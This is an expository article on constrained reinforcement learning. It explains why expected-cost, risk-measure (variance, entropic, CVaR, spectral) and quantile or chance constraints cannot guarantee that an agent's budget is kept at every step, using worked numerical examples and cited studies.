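# Risk-sensitive and quantile-constrained reinforcement learning, and why they cannot guarantee that a budget is kept at every step

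## What it means to keep within a budget at every step

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward in total. Many agents also use something up as they act. A delivery drone drains its battery, a trading program loses money, and a language model consumes tokens (the pieces of text for which its operator pays). The operator usually wants to limit this consumption. Researchers have expressed such limits mathematically as limits on average consumption, on a risk measure (one number that reflects the bad tail of outcomes), on a quantile (the level that consumption stays below with a chosen probability), or on consumption in any single step. An agent can satisfy any one of these limits and still use up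 its budget before it finishes the task.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost for taking each action in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random, giving each available action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, which here lasts H steps.

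Without a budget, a known MDP is easy to solve by working backwards. At the last step, one finds the best action in every state. At each earlier step, one finds the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of what follows. The resulting policy does not depend on past states or actions. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an important property of MDPs that an agent needs neither history nor randomness to act optimally.

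A constrained MDP adds a second number at each step, a cost c, and a budget B. In its most common form the agent must solve

maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ B,

where r is the reward and E stands for the average over episodes. That average runs over every source of chance: the starting state, the environment's response to each action, and any coin the policy itself tosses. This is the expected-cost constraint. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, list four different things an operator might want (that the agent never breaks the limit, that it keeps the limit on average, that it rarely breaks it, or that the expected size of the violation is bounded) and identify the average as the one that constrained reinforcement learning normally adopts.

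### Why the average became standard

The reason is largely mathematical convenience. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. These numbers together are the policy's occupancy measure, a record of how often it visits each state and does each thing there. The expected total cost is then a plain weighted sum, Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a), and so is the expected reward. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out what follows from this. Instead of searching over policies one can search over the q's, and every condition on them is linear:

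- the expected cost stays within the budget: Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ B;
- probability flows correctly from step to step: for each state s and each step h after the first, Σₐ q_h(s, a) = Σ p(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′), where p is the transition probability and the second sum runs over all s′ and a′;
- the first step matches the starting distribution, and no q is negative.

Maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Here the program has one unknown, q_h(s, a), for each combination of state, action and step. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s at step h gives the probability that the policy takes action a there.

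Working backwards no longer works, because the right action in one state now depends on how much of the average budget the policy uses in others. The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose there is a single step with two actions and an average budget of 10 units. One action uses none of the budget and earns no reward, and the other uses 20 units and earns a reward of 1. If q is the probability of taking the second action, the best policy has the largest q that satisfies 20q ≤ 10. This gives q = ½, so the policy takes each action with equal probability.

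Linearity also helps when the model is unknown or too large to write down. Lagrangian methods train an ordinary agent on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the value of this combined signal is the same combination of the two separate values, provided both use the same discount factor. Any existing learning algorithm can therefore train the agent, while an outer loop raises λ when average cost is over the budget and lowers it when average cost is under. The survey's table lists more than twenty algorithms for the expected-cost constraint and two for a limit on total cost that must hold with probability one.

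*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, still gives a limit on expected discounted cost as its first example of a safety constraint. It adds that, with a suitable cost, such a limit can imply a constraint on the probability of being unsafe, though the two are not equivalent.

During learning, even the average cost can exceed the budget, because the agent does not yet know the costs and has to try actions to learn them. Efroni and colleagues therefore bound the violations that accumulate over training rather than rule them out. For the linear-programming methods, they bound the sum of the overshoots alone. For the Lagrangian methods, which need less computation, they could bound only the signed sum, in which overshoots and undershoots cancel. With a budget of 10, a policy that averages 14 units in one episode and a policy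 that averages 6 in the next add up to no violation.

### The hard budget constraint

A tank of fuel calls for something else. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal study of the requirement in constrained MDPs:

P(for all t ≤ H, c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B) = 1.

The running total c₁ + … + c_t is the amount spent up to and including step t. The formula requires this total to stay at or below B at every step of the episode with probability one, so the total never exceeds B in any sequence of events that has a positive probability. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint, which means the same thing as "hard budget constraint".

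Their illustration is a vehicle driving between two cities in the least possible time. The cost of a road is the fuel it burns, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling at a station is a negative cost. The car, they write, "cannot run on expected or future gas". Checking only the total at the end of the trip would let the car run on future gas, and averaging over trips would let it run on expected gas.

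### Final, running and discounted totals

Suppose the tank holds 10 units of fuel, and a route burns 14 before it reaches a station that puts back 6. The final total is 8, which is within the budget, but the car stopped when the running total hit 10. Wherever a cost can be recovered later (through refuelling, a refunded purchase or a trading loss that is made up), the final total can stay within its limit in every episode even if the running total exceeds the budget partway through each one.

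If costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall, so a final total within budget means that every earlier total was within budget too. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this fact to replace one constraint on the whole episode with a constraint at each moment. For tokens or irreversible damage, constraining the final total is therefore equivalent to constraining the running total.

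Jiang and colleagues assume non-negative costs and remark that this is no real restriction, since one can add a positive amount to every cost and enlarge the budget to match. That is right for limits on the final total, which are what they study, but it can fail for a hard budget. Adding 6 to the cost of both steps in the fuel example gives costs of 20 and 0 and an enlarged budget of 22. The new running total never exceeds 22, so the breach is hidden even though the car still runs out of fuel. The shift is sound only if the allowance also grows step by step, to 16 after the first step, which the cost of 20 exceeds, and to 22 after the second.

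Discounting also distorts the count. Much of reinforcement learning multiplies the amount at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. This is useful for rewards, partly because it keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. Applied to a budget, it understates late spending. An agent that spends 1 unit on each of 1,000 steps has spent 1,000 units, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), just under 100, and would stay under 100 however long the agent continued. If an agent spends 20 units all at once, a hundred steps into the episode, the discounted amount is about 7.3, which is within a budget of 10. An agent that can earn more reward by exploiting this gap has reason to delay its spending.

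Discounting the cost has little effect over a few steps, which may be why researchers in the field are not strict about it in their definitions. Wachi and colleagues use a discount factor strictly below 1 even in their probability-one limit on cumulative cost. Sootla and colleagues discount the safety cost in their theory but set the factor to 1 for their own method in all experiments. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. This is sensible when the cost is a quantity somebody has to supply, such as fuel, because a unit used late depletes the supply as much as a unit used early.

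### What an average of 10 allows

A budget that holds on average can still be broken in individual episodes. Suppose the total cost of an episode is 0 or 20, with equal probability. The mean is 10, so a budget of 10 holds on average, but half of all episodes reach twice the budget. This is the coin-toss policy from the one-step example above, which the linear program returns as optimal.

An example from McMahan and Zhu shows a further problem with longer episodes. In the first of two steps, the agent incurs a cost of 10 or 0, each with probability ½, whatever it does. In the second, it can spend 10 for a large reward or spend nothing and get no reward. One policy decides the second step by a coin toss, whatever happened in the first. Its expected total is 5 + 5 = 10, so it satisfies the expected-cost constraint, but it spends 20 with probability ¼. Another policy spends 10 at the second step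 if the first cost was 0, and nothing otherwise, so it spends exactly 10 in every episode. Both policies collect the reward half the time and spend 10 on average, so an expected-cost constraint gives no reason to prefer the second. Only the second policy takes account of what the agent has already spent. An agent constrained only on its average cost never needs to do this, because a random policy that depends only on the current state and the step number is always good enough.

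The overshoot has no upper limit either. If the first cost is instead 500 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, its mean is still 5. The coin-tossing policy still averages 10, but it spends 510 in one episode out of 200. Under a hard budget of 10, the problem would have no feasible solution, because no policy can rule out the cost of 500.

If costs are never negative, a limit on the mean total cost restricts how often large overruns can occur, but it allows small ones in nearly every episode. With a mean of at most 10, the total can reach 20 in at most half of all episodes and 100 in at most a tenth (by Markov's inequality). But an agent can exceed 10 in 99 episodes out of 100 and still meet the limit. If its total is 10.1 in those episodes and 0 in the other, the mean is 9.999.

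Trained agents show the same behaviour. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum task in which doing the job well tends to incur safety cost. They set a budget of 40 and trained agents with two standard expected-cost methods, a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation, then evaluated saved policies on 100 episodes each, for five random seeds. Both methods met the budget on average, but only because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Although the pendulum was deterministic, costs varied widely because the agents had learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. On harder navigation tasks, the researchers set the budget at an unconstrained agent's average cost. Both methods lowered the mean but not the variance, and many episodes still exceeded the budget.

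An expected-cost constraint is still reasonable when many episodes share one budget. A company that runs the 0-or-20 agent a thousand times will spend close to 10,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 316, so a small reserve covers the fluctuation. The constraint is inadequate when each episode has its own budget. Jiang and colleagues mention an electric self-driving car that might run out of charge on the road. Charge left over in another car's battery would not help the stranded passengers.

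Constraints on an agent's spending can differ in three ways: which quantity they limit, how they treat chance, and when they are checked. The quantity may be the cost of one step, the running total, the final total, or a discounted final total. The check may happen once at the end of the episode or at every step. The expected-cost constraint limits the mean of the final total, often discounted, and is checked once. The hard budget limits the undiscounted running total at every step, and the probability of exceeding it must be zero. Replacing the mean in the expected-cost constraint with a tail measure or a quantile changes only how the constraint treats chance.

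## Risk measures on the total cost

A risk measure turns the distribution of an episode's total cost X into one number, ρ(X). The constraint is ρ(X) ≤ B, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy it. The aim is to reject policies whose cost is acceptable on average but very high in a few episodes, such as the one above that averages 10 units and spends 510 in one episode out of 200. Researchers have mostly used the variance, the entropic risk and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), each of which bounds large totals in a different way.

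### Variance

The variance of the total, E[X²] − (E[X])², measures spread around the mean in both directions. A limit on variance alone does not restrain spending, since a policy that spends exactly 20 units in every episode has a variance of zero. The operator has to limit the mean as well. Together the two limits bound the tail through Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for any distance d > 0:

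P(X ≥ μ + d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²).

With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 10, d is 5 and the bound is 1/26, or about 3.8%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter. For example, a policy with this mean and standard deviation can spend 10.1 units with probability 3.7% and about 4.8 units otherwise.

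If the total followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it would exceed 10 in only about three of every ten million episodes. Some training methods assume normality, and the assumption can fail badly. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must run as fast as possible on a limited battery. After training, the battery limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean consumption. Under a normal distribution, the breach rate would be around one in a billion, but the measured rate was about two million times higher.

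Their own method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To keep the probability of a breach at or below δ, it requires μ ≤ B and

(1/δ − 1) σ² ≤ (B − μ)².

For δ = 0.02, the mean must lie at least 7 standard deviations below the budget. For δ = one in a million, it must lie about 1,000 standard deviations below. As δ goes to zero, only policies whose total cost never varies can meet this condition. This caution greatly reduces reward. With δ = 0.02, agents in the battery task exceeded the limit in 0.2% of episodes over the second half of training and earned an average reward of 81, while unconstrained agents exceeded it in 69% of episodes and earned 1,321.

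Variance is also hard to optimise. The variance of the total cost depends partly on how much the average costs of different continuations differ, so choosing a less variable continuation from one state can make the total more variable. This breaks the step-by-step improvement that ordinary methods rely on. Prashanth and Fu report that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even when the agent knows the MDP, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

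They also give the example of two policies, one that costs 0 at every step and one that alternates between 100 and −100. Over an even number of steps, both totals are always 0 and have no variance, but the alternating policy's running total reaches 100, which would exceed any smaller budget. Any other risk measure on the final total also gives the two policies the same value.

### Entropic risk

Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought exponential costs into MDPs in 1972. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, describe theirs as one of the earliest risk criteria in the field. In its usual form, the entropic risk is

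ρ_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β > 0.

The exponential gives high-cost episodes far more weight than low-cost ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. Prashanth and Fu show by a series expansion that, for small β, the entropic risk is approximately E[X] + (β/2) Var(X), the mean plus a penalty on variance. As β rises, the worst outcomes dominate. Chow and colleagues remark that β is often hard to choose. It has no direct meaning as a probability, and its effect depends on the units of cost.

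A limit on entropic risk does bound the tail. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity Y satisfies P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a. Setting Y = exp(βX) and a = exp(β(B + t)) gives

P(X ≥ B + t) = P(exp(βX) ≥ exp(β(B + t))) ≤ E[exp(βX)] / exp(β(B + t)).

By definition E[exp(βX)] = exp(βρ_β(X)), which is at most exp(βB) if the policy satisfies the constraint. Hence

P(X ≥ B + t) ≤ exp(−βt).

With β = 1, the agent overshoots the budget by 5 units or more in at most 0.7% of episodes, and by 10 units or more in at most 0.005%. At t = 0, however, the bound is 1, so the constraint puts no useful limit on how often the agent reaches its budget.

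A policy can satisfy an entropic risk limit equal to the budget and still exceed the budget in most episodes. For example, with β = 1 and both the limit and the budget set at 10, a policy that uses 10.1 units in 90% of episodes and none in the rest has an entropic risk of about 9.995, which is within the limit. An operator can bound the probability of reaching the budget by setting the limit lower. If the entropic risk is at most 5, the same argument gives P(X ≥ 10) ≤ exp(−5), or about 0.7%. A wider margin between the limit and the budget makes this bound smaller, but it stays above zero for any finite β.

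### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the average total cost over the worst 1−α fraction of outcomes, so at α = 0.95 it averages the worst 5%. If a policy's total cost is 30 with probability 0.01, 5 with probability 0.04, and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at α = 0.95 is (0.01 × 30 + 0.04 × 5) / 0.05 = 10.

- Its mean is 0.01 × 30 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.5.
- Its 95% quantile is 0, because the total is 0 with probability 0.95.
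- Its 95% CVaR is (0.01 × 30 + 0.04 × 5) / 0.05 = 10.

The policy therefore meets a CVaR limit of 10 exactly, even though it spends three times the budget in one of every hundred episodes on average. The four lower-cost episodes in the tail bring the tail average down to the limit.

Prashanth and Fu write CVaR as the average cost given that the cost exceeds the quantile. This is right for continuous distributions but can be wrong when the distribution has jumps. At α = 0.97 in the example, the quantile is 5 and only the total of 30 exceeds it, so their formula gives 30. But the worst 3% of outcomes consist of 1% at 30 and 2% at 5, which average 13.3.

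A CVaR limit still bounds overruns much more tightly than a limit on the mean. If the worst 5% of totals average at most 10, fewer than 5% of episodes can exceed 10, so the limit also keeps the 95% quantile at or below 10. If costs are non-negative, at most 0.5% of episodes can total 100 or more, because 0.5% of episodes at 100 are enough to bring the average of the worst 5% to 10. A limit of 10 on the mean would allow such totals in up to 10% of episodes. But a CVaR limit does not cap the size of a single overrun. A total that is 10,000 with probability 0.00005, and 0 otherwise, also has a 95% CVaR of 10.

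The guarantee also depends on which cost the CVaR describes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of an episode's undiscounted cost, which suits a budget. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead minimises the CVaR of the single-step cost over the long run, and notes that this measure does not distinguish isolated high-cost periods from clusters of them. For example, an agent might incur a cost of 1 in 5% of its steps, in episodes of 100 steps. If these steps are spread evenly, with five in every episode, each episode totals 5. If they instead occur as twenty consecutive steps in every fourth episode, a quarter of the episodes total 20. The single-step CVaR is the same in both cases.

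### Approaching the worst case

Both entropic risk and CVaR tend to the largest possible total as their settings become more cautious. For entropic risk, suppose the largest total M occurs with probability p. Then E[exp(βX)] lies between p exp(βM) and exp(βM), so that

M − (1/β) log(1/p) ≤ ρ_β(X) ≤ M.

As β grows, the gap on the left shrinks to zero. For CVaR, the tail 1−α eventually becomes smaller than p, and from then on it contains nothing but M. The policy with totals of 30, 5 and 0 gives these values:

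| β | Entropic risk | α | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 0.98 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 0.99 | 30 |

A stricter setting therefore rejects this policy but still allows others with rarer overruns. For policies that spend 20 units with probability p and nothing otherwise, a CVaR limit of 10 allows any p up to (1−α)/2, which is 2.5% at α = 0.95 and 0.5% at α = 0.99. An entropic risk limit of 10 allows any p up to 1/(1 + exp(10β)), or about one episode in 22,000 at β = 1. The permitted probability is above zero for every finite β and every α below 1, and an agent that can choose its actions at random can make p small enough to meet the limit.

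Spectral risk measures make the same point in general terms. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, define them for returns. For costs the definition becomes

ρ_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) φ(u) du,

where Q(u) is the quantile of X at level u, and φ is a set of non-negative weights that never decrease with u and integrate to 1. Constant weights give the mean. Weights of 1/(1−α) above α and zero below give CVaR, and a mixture of these two weightings gives a compromise between mean and CVaR. Ge and Jiang (2024), in *SOREL*, use the same idea in ordinary machine learning, to train models for something between average and worst-case performance.

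For any ordinary function φ, the total weight on the worst fraction p of outcomes goes to zero as p does, so the constraint always allows a sufficiently rare breach. The exception is to put all the weight on the single point u = 1. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the constraint then limits the largest total that can occur, which makes it a hard constraint on the final total.

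### Training an agent under a CVaR constraint

To estimate CVaR directly, one has to find the quantile and then average the costs beyond it, but both change whenever the policy changes. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a form that avoids this difficulty:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[(X − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (X − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the total exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. Raising ν by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes P(X > ν)/(1−α) off the second. The two effects balance where the total exceeds ν with probability 1−α, which is at the quantile. In the example with totals of 30, 5 and 0, the expression equals 10 for every ν from 0 to 5 and is larger everywhere else.

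Chow and colleagues build a Lagrangian method on this formula. They minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward, and they add to it a penalty of λ times the amount by which the expression in braces exceeds B. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes under the current policy and then makes three updates:

- It raises ν if more than a fraction 1−α of the episodes reached it, and lowers ν if fewer did.
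- It gives each episode a score, equal to its task cost plus λ(X − ν)⁺/(1−α), and adjusts the policy so that episodes with high scores become less likely.
- It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above B and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimate is under B.

The step sizes make ν adapt fastest and λ slowest, so ν nearly settles before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before λ changes much. Under standard technical conditions, Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve, though a much better policy may exist. Their CVaR analysis discounts the constrained cost. A budget requires undiscounted cost, and they state that the analysis extends easily to that case.

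The best policy under a CVaR constraint may need to take past costs into account, so Chow and colleagues also give methods that add a variable to the state. The variable starts at ν, the estimated quantile, and falls by the cost of each step (with a correction for discounting). At the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty proportional to how far the variable is below zero. Because the variable starts at the quantile rather than the budget, it doesn't track how much of the budget remains, and the agent can keep incurring costs after the variable falls below zero.

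Yang and colleagues tested how much this memory helps in a small task with a cost limit of 15, where the agent chooses between risky, high-reward states and safe ones. When the constraint applied to the mean, the best policy earned a reward of 15.00 whether or not it took past costs into account. When the constraint applied to the average of the worst tenth of total costs, the best policy without memory earned 9.40, and the best policy that also used the quantile level of its cost so far earned 13.93.

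Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a buyer who must decide each period whether to accept the current price or wait while it rises or falls at random. They set a limit of 3 on the 95% CVaR of the buyer's discounted cost. An ordinary policy-gradient agent paid 1.18 on average, with a CVaR of 4.46. The CVaR-constrained version met the limit with a CVaR of 2.00, but paid 2.00 on average. Another of their algorithms, which uses the extra state variable, reached a CVaR of 2.15 at an average cost of 1.33. The first constrained agent therefore paid more than it needed to, which Chow and colleagues attribute to its converging to a local optimum.

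CVaR is also hard to estimate from samples, because only the episodes in the tail inform the estimate. A batch of 1,000 episodes at α = 0.98 contains about 20 useful ones. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes in the buyer task. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1−α), so estimates become noisier as the constraint becomes stricter. In their battery task, two methods with a CVaR constraint at the 2% level exceeded the limit in 3.8% and 4.8% of episodes, whereas a policy that satisfied the constraint would have exceeded it in fewer than 2%.

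### Training under a spectral constraint

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula generalizes to any spectral risk with bounded weights. Such a risk is the minimum, over a family of increasing convex functions h, of E[h(X)] plus a term that does not depend on the policy. For CVaR, h(X) is (X − ν)⁺/(1−α) and the extra term is ν. Once h is fixed, the constraint becomes a limit on the ordinary average of h(X), a function of the final total.

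This suggests training with an inner loop that finds a good policy for a given h, with the running total included in the state, and an outer loop that searches for the best h. Moghimi and Ku, who optimise a spectral risk instead of constraining it, recompute h directly from the agent's estimate of its return distribution.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) applies the two-level method to constraints. It approximates the weights φ by a step function and learns which candidate function h is most likely to be the best. When the numbers of states, actions and candidates are finite, the method provably converges to an optimum, whereas earlier methods for CVaR constraints had only local guarantees. However, the experiments with simulated robots leave the running total out of the state to make the comparison with other methods fair, so the proof does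 not cover the agents trained in them.

### Learning under an entropic constraint

These training methods all aim at a good final policy. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, instead study how much reward and safety an agent gives up while learning an unknown MDP. They constrain the entropic risk of a utility that must stay high. The constraint is restated here in terms of costs.

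The ordinary approach would be a Lagrangian method, also called primal-dual. Ghosh and Moharrami identify several reasons why it fails here.

One obstacle is that reward and entropic risk cannot be combined into a single reward at each step, as reward and expected cost can. Expected reward is carried from one step to the next by a plain average, but entropic risk is carried by the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Working backwards through the episode therefore does not find the best policy for a given λ.

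Entropic risk is also not a linear function of the occupancy measure, as the earlier two-step example shows. If the state does not record the first cost, the coin-tossing policy has the same occupancy measure as the careful one, which spends 10 only after a free first step. Yet with β = 1, the entropic risk is 18.6 for the coin-tossing policy and 10 for the careful one. Strong duality means that a suitable λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. For expected-cost constraints, strong duality relies on linearity, so it may fail for entropic risk.

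The same two policies illustrate the remaining obstacle, which is that the best policy may depend on the history as well as the current state. Standard proofs assume that it depends only on the current state.

Ghosh and Moharrami start from another formula of the Rockafellar–Uryasev type. In terms of costs,

ρ_β(X) = min over τ of { τ + E[(exp(β(X − τ)) − 1) / β] }.

The algorithm adds a variable to the state that starts at τ and changes by the amount incurred at each step. The exponential term is applied once, at the end of the episode, based on the variable's final value. The constraint is now an ordinary average in the larger state space, so for a fixed τ and λ the agent can again work backwards. The algorithm divides the range of the new variable into a grid, tries each starting value on the grid, and then updates λ. Strong duality may still fail in the larger space, so λ is not guaranteed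 to stay bounded, and the algorithm caps it at K^¼, where K is the number of episodes. The analysis also assumes that some policy based on the current state and the new variable solves the enlarged problem.

The result is a bound on two sums over K episodes. Regret adds up the gaps between the expected reward of the best feasible policy and that of the policy in use. Violation adds up the differences between each policy's entropic risk and the limit. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and with logarithmic factors left out, the bounds that hold with high probability are

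regret: V K^¾ + √(H⁴S²A) K^¾,

violation: V √(H³S²A) K^¾,

where V = (exp(βH) − 1)/β and the constrained quantity lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Both grow more slowly than K, so the bound on the average per episode tends to zero, but only as K^(−¼). Cutting it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The factor V also makes the worst-case limit very expensive to approach. With β = 1 and 20 steps, it is already about 485 million.

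Ghosh and Moharrami ran simulations on a grid of 25 squares with a β of 0.01 or 0.0001, at which the entropic risk is close to the mean. At the strictest of three required levels, the policies from the last of 15,000 episodes still fell short. Ghosh and Moharrami warn that the algorithm may find no feasible policy when β and the required level are both high.

### What "violation" counts

This bound measures violation as a signed sum, so overshoots and undershoots cancel. Efroni and colleagues bound the same kind of sum for Lagrangian methods. Ghosh and Moharrami leave a bound without this cancellation to future work.

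*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints on a policy's average cost. Its "soft" violation is the sum, over all episodes, of the policy's average cost minus the limit, with a negative total counted as zero. Its "hard" violation adds up only the overshoots. If an agent with a limit of 10 alternates between policies with average costs of 14 and 6 for 1,000 episodes, its soft violation is 0 and its hard violation is 2,000. Slow growth in hard violation implies slow growth in soft violation, but not the other way round.

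Exploration adds more violations. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm must sometimes act at random to learn how the environment works, so the policies it executes differ from those it returns. Their bound on hard violation grows as √K for the returned policies and as K^⅞ for the executed ones.

Even hard violation in this sense compares a policy's average or risk with a limit, whereas a hard budget limits the cost of each actual episode. An agent that uses the policy with totals of 30, 5 and 0 in each of 1,000 episodes has no soft or hard violation of a 95% CVaR limit of 10, but it can expect to spend 30 units in about ten of those episodes.

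## Quantile and chance constraints

An operator who mainly wants overruns to be rare can limit how often they happen. For a total cost X and a budget B, a chance constraint requires

P(X > B) ≤ δ,

where δ is the share of episodes in which the operator will tolerate a breach. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call P(X > B) the outage probability, and give as examples an accident in a self-driving car and a lost packet in a telecommunication system.

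A quantile constraint limits a level of cost instead of a probability. The α-quantile of X, which finance calls value at risk, is

q_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α,

and the constraint is q_α(X) ≤ B.

### Why the two are equivalent

If α = 1 − δ, a policy satisfies one constraint exactly when it satisfies the other. Suppose first that P(X > B) ≤ δ. Then P(X ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ = α. The quantile q_α(X) is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α, so it is at most B. Now suppose that q_α(X) ≤ B. The total is at most q_α(X) with probability at least α, so it is also at most B with probability at least α, and therefore P(X > B) ≤ 1 − α = δ.

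A policy that satisfies one constraint always satisfies the other, but the size of a violation can differ greatly between them. Consider a policy that spends 8 units with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.06 and 25 with probability 0.04. With a budget of 10, it overspends in 4% of episodes and its 95% quantile is 10, so it satisfies both constraints. If the probability of 25 rises to 0.06 and that of 10 falls to 0.04, the probability of overspending rises by only two percentage points, but the quantile jumps from 10 to 25. This difference affects training because Lagrangian methods adjust their penalty according to the size of the violation.

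### What a quantile leaves out

Limiting CVaR to B also keeps the quantile q_α(X) at or below B, because CVaR averages the quantiles at levels from α to 1, and none of these is below q_α(X).

The reverse is false. Suppose a policy spends 10 units with probability 0.95 and 1,000 with probability 0.05. Its 95% quantile is 10, so it satisfies a 95% quantile constraint with a budget of 10. Its CVaR at the same level is 1,000 and its mean is 59.5. Replacing the 1,000 with a million would leave the quantile at 10. Once an episode's total has passed 10, further spending does not make the breach count for more, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to limit what it spends pursuing any remaining reward.

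Neither a mean limit nor a quantile limit implies the other. The earlier 0-or-20 policy meets a mean limit of 10 but exceeds the budget in half of episodes, while the 10-or-1,000 policy meets the quantile limit even though its mean is almost six times the budget.

Tangri and Calliess rank the constraints by strictness for a given δ. Every policy that meets their condition on mean and variance also meets the CVaR constraint, and every policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the quantile constraint. The quantile constraint therefore allows the most policies, and the best of them earns at least as much reward as the best policy under either of the stricter conditions.

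Whether the size of a breach should count depends on the application. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurance company setting a premium needs CVaR, because it pays for the whole loss, while a company building a self-driving car needs a quantile to guarantee a limit on the probability of accidents. The size of a breach also matters little when the budget is a vehicle's fuel, because the vehicle stops whether the shortfall is small or large.

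### Counting breaches directly

The simplest way to train under a chance constraint is to assign a cost of 1 at the end of an episode if its total X exceeded B, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is P(X > B), so any method for expected-cost constraints can in principle keep it below δ.

As with CVaR, few episodes in a batch are informative. If the breach probability is 0.01%, about 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no breach. Tangri and Calliess show that as the breach probability p falls, the relative variance of both the estimate and its gradient grows in proportion to 1/p.

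They tested this approach with constrained policy optimisation on their battery task, a navigation task and a small grid world. With a target of 2%, the trained agents breached in 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of episodes. Their Cantelli method breached in 0.2% of episodes on the battery task and averaged 1.1% and 1.6% on the other two. Even so, 4 of its 30 training runs on each of those other two tasks settled above the 2% target.

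### Why the policy gradient does not apply to a quantile

A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases some objective. Most modern methods estimate it by comparing the expected result of each action with the average for the same state. This works for expected cost because the expected cost from a state is the average of the immediate cost plus the expected cost from the next state.

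Quantiles do not combine in this way. Suppose the agent spends nothing on the first step and then moves to state A or state B with equal probability. From A it always spends 0, and from B it spends 20 with probability 0.08 and 0 otherwise. The 95% quantile is 0 from A and 20 from B, which average to 10. But from the start, the agent spends 20 with probability 0.04, so the true 95% quantile is 0. An algorithm that computed earlier quantiles by averaging later ones would train the agent on the wrong number.

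Jung and colleagues look for a correction that turns the quantile back into an average. They want an added cost c̃ for which

q_α(s₀) ≈ E[ Σ γᵗ (c(s_t, a_t) + c̃(s_t, a_t)) ],

where s₀ is the starting state and q_α(s) is the quantile of the discounted cost from state s onwards. If c̃ does not depend on the policy being trained, the ordinary policy gradient applies to the right-hand side.

To find c̃, they first show that the quantile is approximately a weighted average:

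q_α(s) ≈ E[ μ · (c(s, a) + γ q_α(s′)) ].

The weight μ is proportional to the probability density of the total at q_α(s), given this action and next state s′. The weights average 1. Continuations that often finish near the quantile get more weight because small changes in them move the quantile more.

For example, suppose the current step uses none of the budget, there is no discounting, and a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The actions lead to states with 95% quantiles of 12 and 8, so a plain average gives 10. Suppose the density near the overall quantile is 0.03 after the first action and 0.01 after the second. The average density is 0.02, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the weighted average is ½(1.5 × 12) + ½(0.5 × 8) = 11. The overall 95% quantile is exactly 11 if both cumulative distributions are straight lines between 8 and 12.

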